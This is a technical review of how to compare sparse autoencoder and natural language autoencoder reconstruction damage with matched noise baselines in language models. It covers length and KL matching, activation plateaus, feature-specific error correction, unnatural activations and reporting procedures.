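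A reconstruction can lose important information and still have a cosine near 1 with the original activation. Suppose an activation measures 100 along one dominant direction and 10 in all other directions combined. A reconstruction that keeps only the dominant part loses everything specific to the token, yet its cosine with the original is 0.995. In a similar real case, Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A rule such as "accept any cosine above 0.99" would be worthless in such cases, but angle-matched noise is still a fair control because it rotates the activation by the same angle as the reconstruction does.

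### One length per token or one per text

Matching at each token also preserves where in the text the displacement happens. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) does this for edits meant to stop a model from revealing personal information. If an edit changes feature $f$, which has amount $z_t$ at token $t$ and dictionary direction $d_f$, the control uses the direction of another feature $g$ from the same dictionary:

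$$m_t = \lVert z_t\, d_f \rVert, \qquad x_t' = x_t + \alpha\, m_t\,\frac{d_g}{\lVert d_g \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, and the control runs with 20 different choices of $g$. Where $f$ is inactive, $m_t$ is zero, so neither the edit nor the control changes anything.

Using the average error length for the noise at every token is simpler but makes the noise too weak. Suppose damage grows with the square of the length and two tokens are equally sensitive. Errors of length 1 and 3 then do damage proportional to $1 + 9 = 10$, while noise of length 2 at both tokens does damage proportional to $4 + 4 = 8$.

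Matching the total length corrects this average, but the noise can still be distributed across tokens differently from the reconstruction error. Suppose the reconstruction errors at two tokens have lengths 3 and 4, and an error of length $\varepsilon$ does $0.001\,\varepsilon^2$ nats of damage at the first token and $0.009\,\varepsilon^2$ at the second. The total damage is 0.153 nats. Noise with lengths 4 and 3 has the same total length but does only 0.097 nats of damage. A researcher could mistake that difference for an effect of direction.

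### Zhang and colleagues' comparison of strength controls

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) measures how much the choice of what to hold equal changes the result. Its displacements are deliberate edits to SAE features rather than reconstruction errors, but the matching problem is the same.

They used pairs of five-word openings such as "The farmer near the doctors" and "The farmers near the doctors", after which the model should prefer "is" and "are" respectively. One opening was the donor and the other the recipient. For a fixed group of SAE features, they subtracted the recipient's feature values from the donor's at each token except the first and last, converted the difference back into a vector, and added it to the recipient's activations. They counted the edit as a transfer if the model then ranked the donor's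 verb above the recipient's.

The amounts of the features aren't unique. The SAE's encoder gives one set, but another set can reconstruct the activation at least as well using the same active directions. Zhang and colleagues computed an alternative by least squares, with the amounts kept non-negative. This changed both the length and the direction of the edit. They then rescaled the new edit to match the encoder's edit and measured how far apart the two edits' effects on the "is"–"are" logit difference remained. Writing $v_t$ for the new edit at token $t$ and $v_t^E$ for the encoder's, the multipliers were

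$$\text{total length: } \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert v_t^E \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{each position: } \frac{\lVert v_t^E \rVert}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

No formula gives the multiplier for output matching, so multipliers between 0 and 2 were tried for each input until the KL divergence came within 1% of the encoder edit's.

On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 0.181 logits with total length matched, 0.021 with KL matched, and in between with position-by-position matching. These gaps are small compared with the median effect of the encoder's edit, which was 3.33 logits on earlier inputs with the same setup. With total length matched, the alternative edit still lost 11 of the 175 transfers that the encoder's edit produced and gained one elsewhere. With KL matched, it reproduced every decision.

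The order was reversed on a second task, in which the model had to continue with "himself" or "herself" after a sentence about a male or female worker. On 24 inputs to Gemma-2-2B, the gap was 0.012 logits with position-by-position matching, 0.047 with KL matching and 0.085 with total-length matching. The two edits were almost parallel here, with a cosine near 0.998, but they divided their length differently among the tokens, which a single multiplier per text can't correct, however it is chosen.

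The gender result is weaker evidence. Only 24 of the 42 eligible inputs could be matched at every position, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the comparison. The model and feature group changed along with the task, so the reversal can't be attributed to the task alone.

Matching the length of edits at every position isn't enough when their directions differ. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues constructed feature amounts that reconstructed the activations essentially as well as the encoder's. At each token, the resulting edits had the same length as the encoder's but a different direction, with a median cosine of 0.83 between them. On 478 inputs to Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between the two was 0.752 logits. Rescaling to equal KL reduced it to 0.028.

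A further 26 inputs never reached the target KL within the allowed range, and their gap before rescaling was 1.975 logits. Comparing only the successful matches would leave out these hardest cases. Matching by length can also fail, because rounding in 16-bit arithmetic changes a small displacement when it is added to a large activation. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the lengths of displacements after rounding and rejected any that were off by more than 0.1%.

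### Why matching KL is circular

Scaling random noise to produce the same KL divergence as an SAE's error makes it impossible to test whether the error increases KL divergence more than noise does, because the ratio of the two is then 1 for every SAE, good or bad.

There is a milder version of this problem when the outcome is something else that the KL divergence already includes. Let $A$ be the set containing the two answer words, $p_A$ the probability that the intact model gives them together, and $K_A$ and $K_R$ the divergences within the answers and within the rest of the vocabulary. Then

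$$D_{KL} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R,$$

where $K_M$ measures the change in $p_A$ itself. If the two answers held nearly all the probability, the total would be almost entirely $K_A$. Matching it would then leave only two possible values for the logit difference, one on either side of the intact model's.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this by removing both answers and matching $K_R$ alone. On the 304 Llama inputs, the gap was 0.029 logits, little worse than with full KL, so the good agreement didn't depend on including the answers, though they point out that the remaining vocabulary may still carry related information. On 40 gender inputs, the same procedure increased the gap from 0.089 to 0.139, even though every input met the matching criterion. It brought the divergence over the other words closer to the encoder edit's but moved the divergence within the answers further from it.

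This kind of matching also uses the outputs for the input being evaluated, so Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a diagnostic. Choosing one multiplier from other inputs avoids this problem but works much less well. For the constructed edits in Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average gap only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

Output matching is legitimate for testing what kind of change a displacement causes. In one small test, Zhang and colleagues weakened the grammatical edit until its KL divergence roughly matched that of an edit to a random group of features, at around 0.0011 nats. The grammatical edit moved the "is"–"are" difference by 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random group. The test used only one random group and the 25 of 34 inputs that could be matched, but it shows that edits with about the same KL divergence can change the output in very different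 ways.

Reconstruction errors can also be compared with noise by holding damage equal and measuring length. The result is $\alpha^*/\varepsilon$, where $\alpha^*$ is the length at which noise does as much damage as the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is the length of the reconstruction error. If damage grew exactly with the square of length, which it doesn't in practice, this would be the square root of the usual ratio of damage at equal length. Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would then mean that noise has to be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the SAE's error to do the same damage.

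### How damage grows with length

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim kept the direction of each SAE's error fixed and measured the effect of varying its length from 0 to 101, which is more than the average distance between two real activations. Most of the resulting curves start with a plateau where the error has little effect, then rise roughly in a straight line. For ordinary SAEs, the whole curves are similar to those for covariance-shaped noise, and SAEs that use fewer features per token have more harmful error directions.

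End-to-end SAEs behave differently. Their reconstructions tend to be far from the original activation yet do little damage. Along their error directions, damage stays low up to a length of about 50, then climbs steeply. Braun and colleagues introduced these SAEs in 2024 and trained two versions. The first minimises the KL divergence from the model's original output. The second also penalises errors in the activations of later layers, because the first might reach the right output through different computations.

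The verdict therefore depends on the length used for the comparison. In a made-up version of these curves, noise of length $\alpha$ does damage of $10^{-4}\alpha^2$, while an end-to-end SAE's error direction at the same length does damage of $10^{-5}\alpha^2 + 4 \times 10^{-8}\alpha^4$.

| Length | Noise | End-to-end error direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 1.1 |
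| 80 | 0.640 | 1.702 | 2.7 |

The same direction appears to do a quarter as much damage as noise at one length and nearly three times as much at another. Output training could plausibly produce such curves, since it tests an error only at its actual length and so does not discourage damage at greater lengths.

The relevant length for judging a reconstruction is the error's own, because the SAE never returns the more distant points. But matching the noise to that length gives SAEs with long errors an easier comparison. Suppose two SAEs both do 0.03 nats of damage, with errors of length 10 and 30. On the invented noise curve, the matched noise does 0.01 and 0.09 nats of damage, so the ratios of SAE damage to noise damage are 3 and 0.33. The second SAE looks nine times better, although both damage the model's predictions equally. Plotting both curves and marking each SAE's $\varepsilon$ makes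 this visible.

The curves are less informative about how sparsity affects end-to-end SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim write that the effect of sparsity reverses between short and long displacements, but they mostly describe the same order in both ranges, with sparser SAEs doing more damage.

### Natural language autoencoders have no length to match

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into ordinary text and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description, and the reconstructor receives only that description and returns a vector. Training rewards the pair for bringing the vector close to the original activation. The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance.

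That score ignores length. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the normalization as $N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h \rVert$ for a vector with $d$ coordinates, which makes the mean squared error a function of the angle alone:

$$\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert N(x) - N(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(x, \hat{x}))$$

Doubling the reconstruction's length wouldn't change its score, so a researcher has to choose a length before splicing it in. With 70% of the variance explained, the average cosine between reconstruction and original is at least 0.85. If an original has length 10 and its reconstruction is at exactly that cosine, the reconstruction's length is still undetermined.

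| Length given to the reconstruction | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| 8.5, the closest possible | 5.3 |
| 10, the original's own length | 5.5 |
| 14, an invented average over other tokens | 7.6 |

Rescaling the reconstruction to the original activation's length is the natural choice, but it adds information that the description may not have contained. Using the average length instead tests the description alone but increases the error.

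When the reconstruction is rescaled to the original activation's length, the matching baseline rotates the original activation by the same angle in a random direction. A perpendicular step as long as the reconstruction error gives a smaller angle, and these errors are large enough for the difference to matter. At a cosine similarity of 0.85, the reconstruction lies 31.8° from the original, but the perpendicular step turns the activation by only 28.7°. If later layers responded only to direction, and damage grew with the square of the distance on the unit sphere, using the perpendicular step would understate the baseline's damage by about 18%.

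Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do splice, but in case studies with edited descriptions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description at the end of the first line so that it pointed to "mouse", and replaced the activation with the new reconstruction, rescaled to the original's length:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; \lVert x \rVert\,\frac{\hat{x}_{\text{edit}}}{\lVert \hat{x}_{\text{edit}} \rVert}$$

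This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions, scaled to a multiple of the activation's length, worked better in Opus. When the difference was scaled to at least half the activation's length, "rabbit" disappeared, though fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house".

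Another of their experiments uses a random vector as the control. A system prompt told Opus that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This supports a causal role for the edited direction, but it doesn't test whether an unedited reconstruction preserves what the model was going to do.

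Later work mostly evaluates the text or the geometry. *VERS* (2026) adds one fixed direction, built from edited descriptions, at paragraph boundaries and doesn't replace activations with reconstructions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the cosine with a floor, the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{x}, x) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

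A cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 0.75 if the floor is 0.6, but 0.875 if the floor is 0.2. This score is like loss recovered, but it uses cosine similarity instead of loss and mismatched activations instead of an ablation. The paper states that its use of "faithfulness" doesn't cover the model's downstream computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to variance explained, because it compares vectors and not the claims in the description.

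There is also evidence that a better reconstruction score can come with less useful text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions revealed things such as the period in which a book was written or the technique behind a mathematical answer. Scores on both tests rose early in training and then declined, while the reconstruction reward kept improving.

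No published test seems to replace activations with unedited NLA reconstructions and compare the damage with that from random noise at the same angle from the original activation. A second control could use the reconstruction of an unrelated token's description, rotated to that same angle, similar to the borrowed errors for SAEs.

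## When the altered activation is one the model never produces

Two altered activations can match in length and angle but differ in how closely they resemble activations the model produces. Training adapts a model's later layers to the activations that its earlier layers produce, and a reconstruction, an ablated value or a noisy activation may lie outside that range. Any damage may then occur because the new vector lacks information that the later layers use, or because those layers poorly process a vector unlike any they handled in training.

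A random baseline controls for the second cause only if the noisy activation is about as unnatural as the reconstruction and the later layers react to both in the same way. A poor SAE can look good if the noisy activation is much more unnatural than the reconstruction, and a decent SAE can look bad if the noise has little effect on the later layers.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* discusses the possibility that an SAE reconstruction might give later MLP blocks such an unusual input that they fail to compute the features they normally would. It calls this plausible but says it doesn't explain why patching in the errors by themselves raised the logit of an alternative verb, as if the errors contained information about the prompt.

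### Real vectors in the wrong context

Resampling uses activations that the model did produce, but it may combine them in ways the model never does. When a text about Paris receives an activation from a text about Rome, as in the earlier example, attention heads in later layers still attend to the other positions, which contain information about Paris.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for swaps of single coordinates. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with that of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $1.41\,r$ from the center. Swaps are certain to stay inside a set only if each coordinate can take any of its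 values regardless of the others.

The same argument works if we join the activations at all positions into one long vector and swap a whole position instead of a coordinate. The rest of the text constrains the activation at each position, so a swap can create a combination of activations that the model never produces.

Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how an unnatural combination can mislead. A small network makes a decision from the sign of

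$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4),$$

and on natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. The activation $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives $y = 1$, and $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $y = -1$. Copying just the second coordinate from the second activation into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The decision flips, as if $h_2$ normally controlled it. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

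A reconstruction can fail in the same way. Suppose an SAE returns $(3, 1.5, -1, -1)$ for the second activation. This reconstruction preserves $h_3$ and $h_4$ exactly, so it contains everything the network normally uses to decide, but splicing it in changes $y$ to 0.5 and makes the decision wrong.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel measured how GPT-2 small's output changes as an activation moves away from its starting point. They rotated the early-layer activation of the last of 10 tokens toward random targets, keeping its length fixed. When they started from a real activation, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, at which point the activation had moved $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times its own length. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones, the divergence rose immediately.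 They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

Their other result, that moving toward real activations does more damage, is less secure. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note that the baseline effects he found with Lee might largely explain it. He did not withdraw the finding about plateaus in that note.

Some of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small displacement and so starts flat in any smooth model. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-like KL curve even when they altered activations just before the model converts them to logits, where no layers remain to correct the change. They therefore preferred to measure how far the final layer's activation moves. By that measure, the plateau is a gentle slope followed by a sharp rise.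 The choice of measure can't explain the contrast between real and artificial starting points, though, because Heimersheim and Mendel used the same one for both.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a sum of SAE features behaves like a real activation. They built one set of artificial activations by replacing each active feature with another that is active about as often. For a second set, they also copied the angles between each activation's strongest feature and the others. They then moved each activation toward a random target and recorded how far it went before the final layer's activation had shifted by 20 units. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The second set's plateaus were about as flat as those of Gaussian samples, and the first set's were less flat. So the model can respond differently to a vector than to a real activation even when the vector consists entirely of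 dictionary directions in realistic amounts.

SAE reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, and moving toward a reconstruction had nearly the same effect as moving toward the real activation. On average, the final layer's response rose most steeply after 41.5 steps toward a reconstruction, 41.1 toward the real activation and 52.5 toward a Gaussian target. This is fairly direct evidence that SAE reconstructions are not especially unusual inputs for the model. It covers only one early layer of GPT-2 small and only the last token, whereas a splice usually changes every position at once.

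Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved activations from one prompt's value to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated prompts, the output usually stayed near its first value, jumped, and then stayed near its second. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

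In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output also changed almost linearly between near-synonymous prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that the two activations share a region. They saw similar results in several other model families but name Gemma as an exception.

In 2025, researchers traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks. They moved the last token's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When they froze every MLP block's output at its average over this path, the plateau disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs had little effect. Each extra layer between the altered activation and the point of measurement made the plateau flatter and its edge sharper. Random noise added early therefore passes through more layers that can absorb it, so the ratio of SAE damage to noise damage can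 vary with depth even if the SAEs are equally good.

Artificial activations can match the covariance of real ones and still behave differently in the model. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed real activations and covariance-matched Gaussian ones through single layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how their lengths changed. Real activations usually grew a little, while the Gaussian ones often shrank. At the layer in each model where this difference was clearest, a randomly chosen real activation grew more than a randomly chosen Gaussian one with probability 0.965 to 0.997.

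After more layers, the Gaussian activations began to grow at the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving unnatural activations back toward natural regions. The result makes long covariance-shaped displacements harder to defend as a baseline, but it doesn't show that short ones are bad, because replacing an activation with a Gaussian sample is a much more drastic change than adding a short displacement to it.

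### How a model could absorb noise

The usual explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature also produces small false readings on others. A model that computes with such features has to suppress small readings while letting large ones through, which is called error correction.

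A threshold would have this effect. Suppose a model has 24,576 features in 768 dimensions and does not respond to any change below 2 units along a feature's direction. An isotropic displacement of length 10 typically moves the activation by 0.36 units along each feature's direction, and the largest of the 24,576 changes would be only about 1.5 units, so the model responds to none of them. A displacement of the same length along a single feature's direction is five times the threshold, so the model does respond to it.

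If SAE errors are concentrated on a few features, such as those the SAE left out, that alone would make them do more damage than isotropic noise. Covariance-shaped noise largely fixes the separate problem of quiet directions, but it may not fix the threshold problem, because a covariance-shaped displacement can still be spread thinly over thousands of features. Heimersheim and Mendel estimate that two real activations differ in only a couple of hundred features, which favors real-difference noise.

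### Testing for error correction with an exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model responds more strongly to a displacement along one feature than to an equally long mixture of two. They model the response to a displacement $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\right),$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature direction of length one, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to it, and $F$ is some function of the total. The exponent $p$ is the quantity of interest.

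If $p = 2$, the sum is a quadratic form, like the approximation to KL divergence used earlier. A quadratic form has at most as many independent sensitive axes as the activation has dimensions, so it can't respond more strongly to thousands of features than to their mixtures. If $p$ is above 2, concentrating a displacement on one feature gives a larger response than dividing it between two.

To estimate $p$ for a pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did the following.

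1. They made the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation.
2. They rotated the activation toward the first direction until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold, and called that angle $\alpha_1$. They found $\alpha_2$ for the second direction in the same way.
3. They repeated this for mixtures, where $\varphi$ runs from 0° (all first direction) to 90° (all second), and recorded the angle $\alpha$ for each.
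4. They chose the $p$ that best fitted

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

Dividing by $\sin\alpha_1$ and $\sin\alpha_2$ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so a high exponent doesn't just show that both are sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, a displacement along an equal mixture of the two must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as one along either direction alone to have the same effect. That factor is 1 for $p = 2$ and approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows.

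These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the displacement at layer 2:

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (average difference between prompts that differ in one concept) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
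| Average of 30 differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |

All three kinds of candidate feature had exponents above 2, though only just for the optimised directions. The controls stayed close to 2. Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, and their exponent fell steadily toward 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated them toward random directions.

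With an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only 6% longer than a perturbation along one of them to have the same effect. The factor grows as noise is spread over more directions. For $n$ perpendicular, equally sensitive directions, it is $n^{1/2 - 1/p}$, or about 1.8 for $n = 768$. Gurnee's ratios implied that isotropic noise had to be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as an SAE's error to do equal damage, so error correction could in principle produce a gap of that size. The calculation is generous to that explanation, however, because it assumes the whole SAE error lies along one feature, and it uses an exponent from a different model.

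The last control in the table differs slightly from the real-difference noise that Lee and Heimersheim used, because it averages 30 differences. Averaging spreads the displacement over more features than a single difference would, so the test doesn't show whether a model responds to a single difference as it does to diffuse noise.

A high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximised the exponent and, in preliminary results, found many that didn't otherwise behave like features.

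### Simpler explanations of plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that their first result might mean only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unusual inputs. A reader of their report argued that the findings would follow even without superposition, as long as the model worked properly and represented concepts as directions. The reply was that the findings indeed didn't require superposition, but still required some kind of error correction.

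Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list other possible explanations for the plateaus. Models might learn a general robustness in training. Or real activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the later layers might push activations that are slightly off this surface back onto it, without treating any fixed set of directions as features.

The exponent is harder to explain away than the plateaus. The candidate features and the controls went through the same procedure, so a general tolerance of small displacements should apply to both.

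Under any of these explanations, many small random displacements have little effect on a trained model, and isotropic noise can do little damage even when it is as long as the SAE's error. How to correct the baseline depends on the explanation. If the model tolerates diffuse noise in particular, the baseline should be about as concentrated on features as the SAE's error. If it tolerates departures from a curved surface, the baseline should leave that surface to the same extent as the reconstruction does.

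### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues checked how often common interventions produce unnatural activations. In one case, they compared 2,000 reconstructions from an SAE on layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with real activations. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. The reconstructions were farther from real activations than two sets of real activations were from each other. The same was true of activations produced by two kinds of patching.

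They call a departure harmless if it doesn't change the output of the later layers. For a displacement $v$, this means that $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every natural activation $x$, where $\psi$ is the rest of the model. Such a displacement could still undermine a claim about what happens inside $\psi$, because it could change the output of an intermediate layer and a later layer could cancel the change.

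A departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in their term, if it produces its result through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network predicts class A when the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$ and is zero for all natural inputs. They add the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit then outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0. The network switches to class A, as the experimenter hoped, but it does so through a unit that never contributes to class A on natural inputs.

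Hidden pathways therefore affect low damage scores as well as high ones. A reconstruction could preserve the model's predictions through computations that the model never performs on real activations. Grant and colleagues also show that a departure from real activations can be harmless in one context and change the output in another, so a splice that does no damage on one kind of text may do damage on another.

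### Scoring detectors against planted pathways

In an ordinary model nobody knows which interventions work through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding pathways themselves to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to an MLP block, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any test prompt. The unit stays silent until an intervention pushes the activation further along $u$ than any prompt does. To label an intervention, they switched the pathways off and checked whether its effect on the answer disappeared.

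They then tested which detectors could identify interventions that produced the intended answer through a planted pathway. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks such a case above a genuine success, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

Measuring how far the altered activation lies from real ones worked badly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest real activation and distance from the local surface of real activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task. The wrong successes tended to be closer to real activations than the genuine successes were, possibly because a planted pathway needs only a small change to the activation, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

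Looking at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of every later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer. They then reran the altered model with each neuron held within its range and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. When they first moved the later activations onto the local surface of real ones, the score rose to 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but not for the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B.

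In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their ranges. This is only partly reassuring, because the same criterion detected 80–94% of the planted cases it was built for but at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

Liu and Chen tested patching rather than SAE reconstructions. Their closest result to the SAE case concerns distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to patch by optimising for the desired answer. On the "he" or "she" task, when pathways that push neurons out of range were available, 81–100% of the method's successes got most of their effect from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

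End-to-end SAEs could find similar shortcuts, which supports Braun and colleagues' precaution of also penalising errors in later layers.

### Checks for unnatural activations

A researcher who has computed the reconstructions and the noisy activations can run several checks on both. Comparing the results matters more than either result alone.

1. Measure the distance from each altered activation to its nearest real neighbors, and do the same for held-out real activations. If the noisy activations are much further out than the reconstructions, the baseline is not matched for strangeness. Given Liu and Chen's results, this distance should not be used to decide whether a departure is harmful.
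2. Record how much the activation's length changes over the next layer or two. This costs almost nothing, and Finlayson and colleagues found that it separates real from Gaussian activations well at many layers. It is less clear how well it works for a real activation with a little noise added.
3. Test for a plateau. Start from the reconstruction, from the noisy activation and from the original, add the same small random displacements to each, and measure how far a late layer's activation moves. A reconstruction that lacks the original's plateau is probably in an unnatural region.
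4. Force later neurons to stay within their natural ranges and repeat the splice. If the damage falls sharply, some of it came from activity that real inputs don't cause. If the damage was low and now rises, the good score may have depended on such activity. Liu and Chen defined the ranges separately for each answer, so for ordinary text a researcher would have to use looser ranges, and no one seems to have tested how well that works. Other layers can also compensate for the clamping, which makes the size of the change approximate.

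The fourth check should also include the intact model, because clamping can change its predictions slightly even on real activations. That change has to be subtracted before the rest can be attributed to the splice.

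## Running and reporting the comparison

The experiment runs the same texts through the model once with its original activations, once with the SAE's reconstructions, and many times with each kind of noise.

### The procedure

1. Choose the layer, the texts and the measure of damage before looking at any results. Use texts the SAE did not see in training, and record which document each one came from.
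2. Set aside the first token of each text and any token with a very large activation, using a written rule such as "longer than ten times the median". Leave the original activations in place there, and keep those tokens out of the covariance matrix, the noise and the averages. If the SAE is supposed to handle them, report them separately.
3. Run the intact model and record its activations and predictions. Then overwrite every activation with itself and confirm that the KL divergence is zero.
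4. Splice in the reconstructions and record the KL divergence at every token.
5. Build several baselines with the same length as the error at each token: isotropic, covariance-shaped, real-difference, and the rescaled error of a token from another text.
6. Convert every altered activation to the number format the model uses, subtract the original, and measure the length that remains.
7. Splice in each baseline, and repeat with fresh random draws.
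8. Add up the damage within each text, divide the SAE's total by each baseline's total, and resample whole texts to get an interval.
9. Report every baseline and every draw, including the unflattering ones.

The length check catches rounding errors. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can only represent multiples of 0.5. Adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 100 therefore leaves it unchanged, and adding 0.3 moves it by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues counted edits that failed their length check as attempts but left them out of the comparison. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, 109 of 112 inputs passed at every position. The inputs that failed may be unusual, so readers need to know how many there were.

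*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) includes a matching report. The study looked for the parts of a vision-language model that respond to frightening images, and tested whether strengthening that response made the model more likely to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. For each set of neurons and its random controls, the report lists the number of neurons, their layers and their average activation, so that the matching is "verifiable rather than asserted". A matching report for noise baselines could list the realised length, the cosine with the original activation and the number of rejected draws.

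It also helps to run an SAE that is known to be broken. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, in part by shuffling the decoder so that each feature added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. Three of the six benchmarks gave the shuffled SAE practically the same score as the intact one, because they depend only on which features are active. Splicing does use the decoder, so if shuffling it barely changes the damage, there is probably a bug in the code.

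### Dividing totals or averaging ratios

Let $a_t$ be the damage from the reconstruction at token $t$, and $b_t$ the damage from the noise. As with the indirect-object scores, dividing the totals can give a very different result from averaging the ratios at each token. Here is an invented example:

| Token | SAE damage (nats) | Noise damage (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 |
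| B | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.150 | 2 |

The totals are 0.330 and 0.171, which gives a ratio of 1.9. The average of the three ratios is 4.3, mostly because of token A, where neither displacement did much. Dividing totals is also a kind of average, but one that weights each token by how much damage the noise did there:

$$\frac{\sum_t a_t}{\sum_t b_t} = \sum_t \left(\frac{b_t}{\sum_s b_s}\right)\frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

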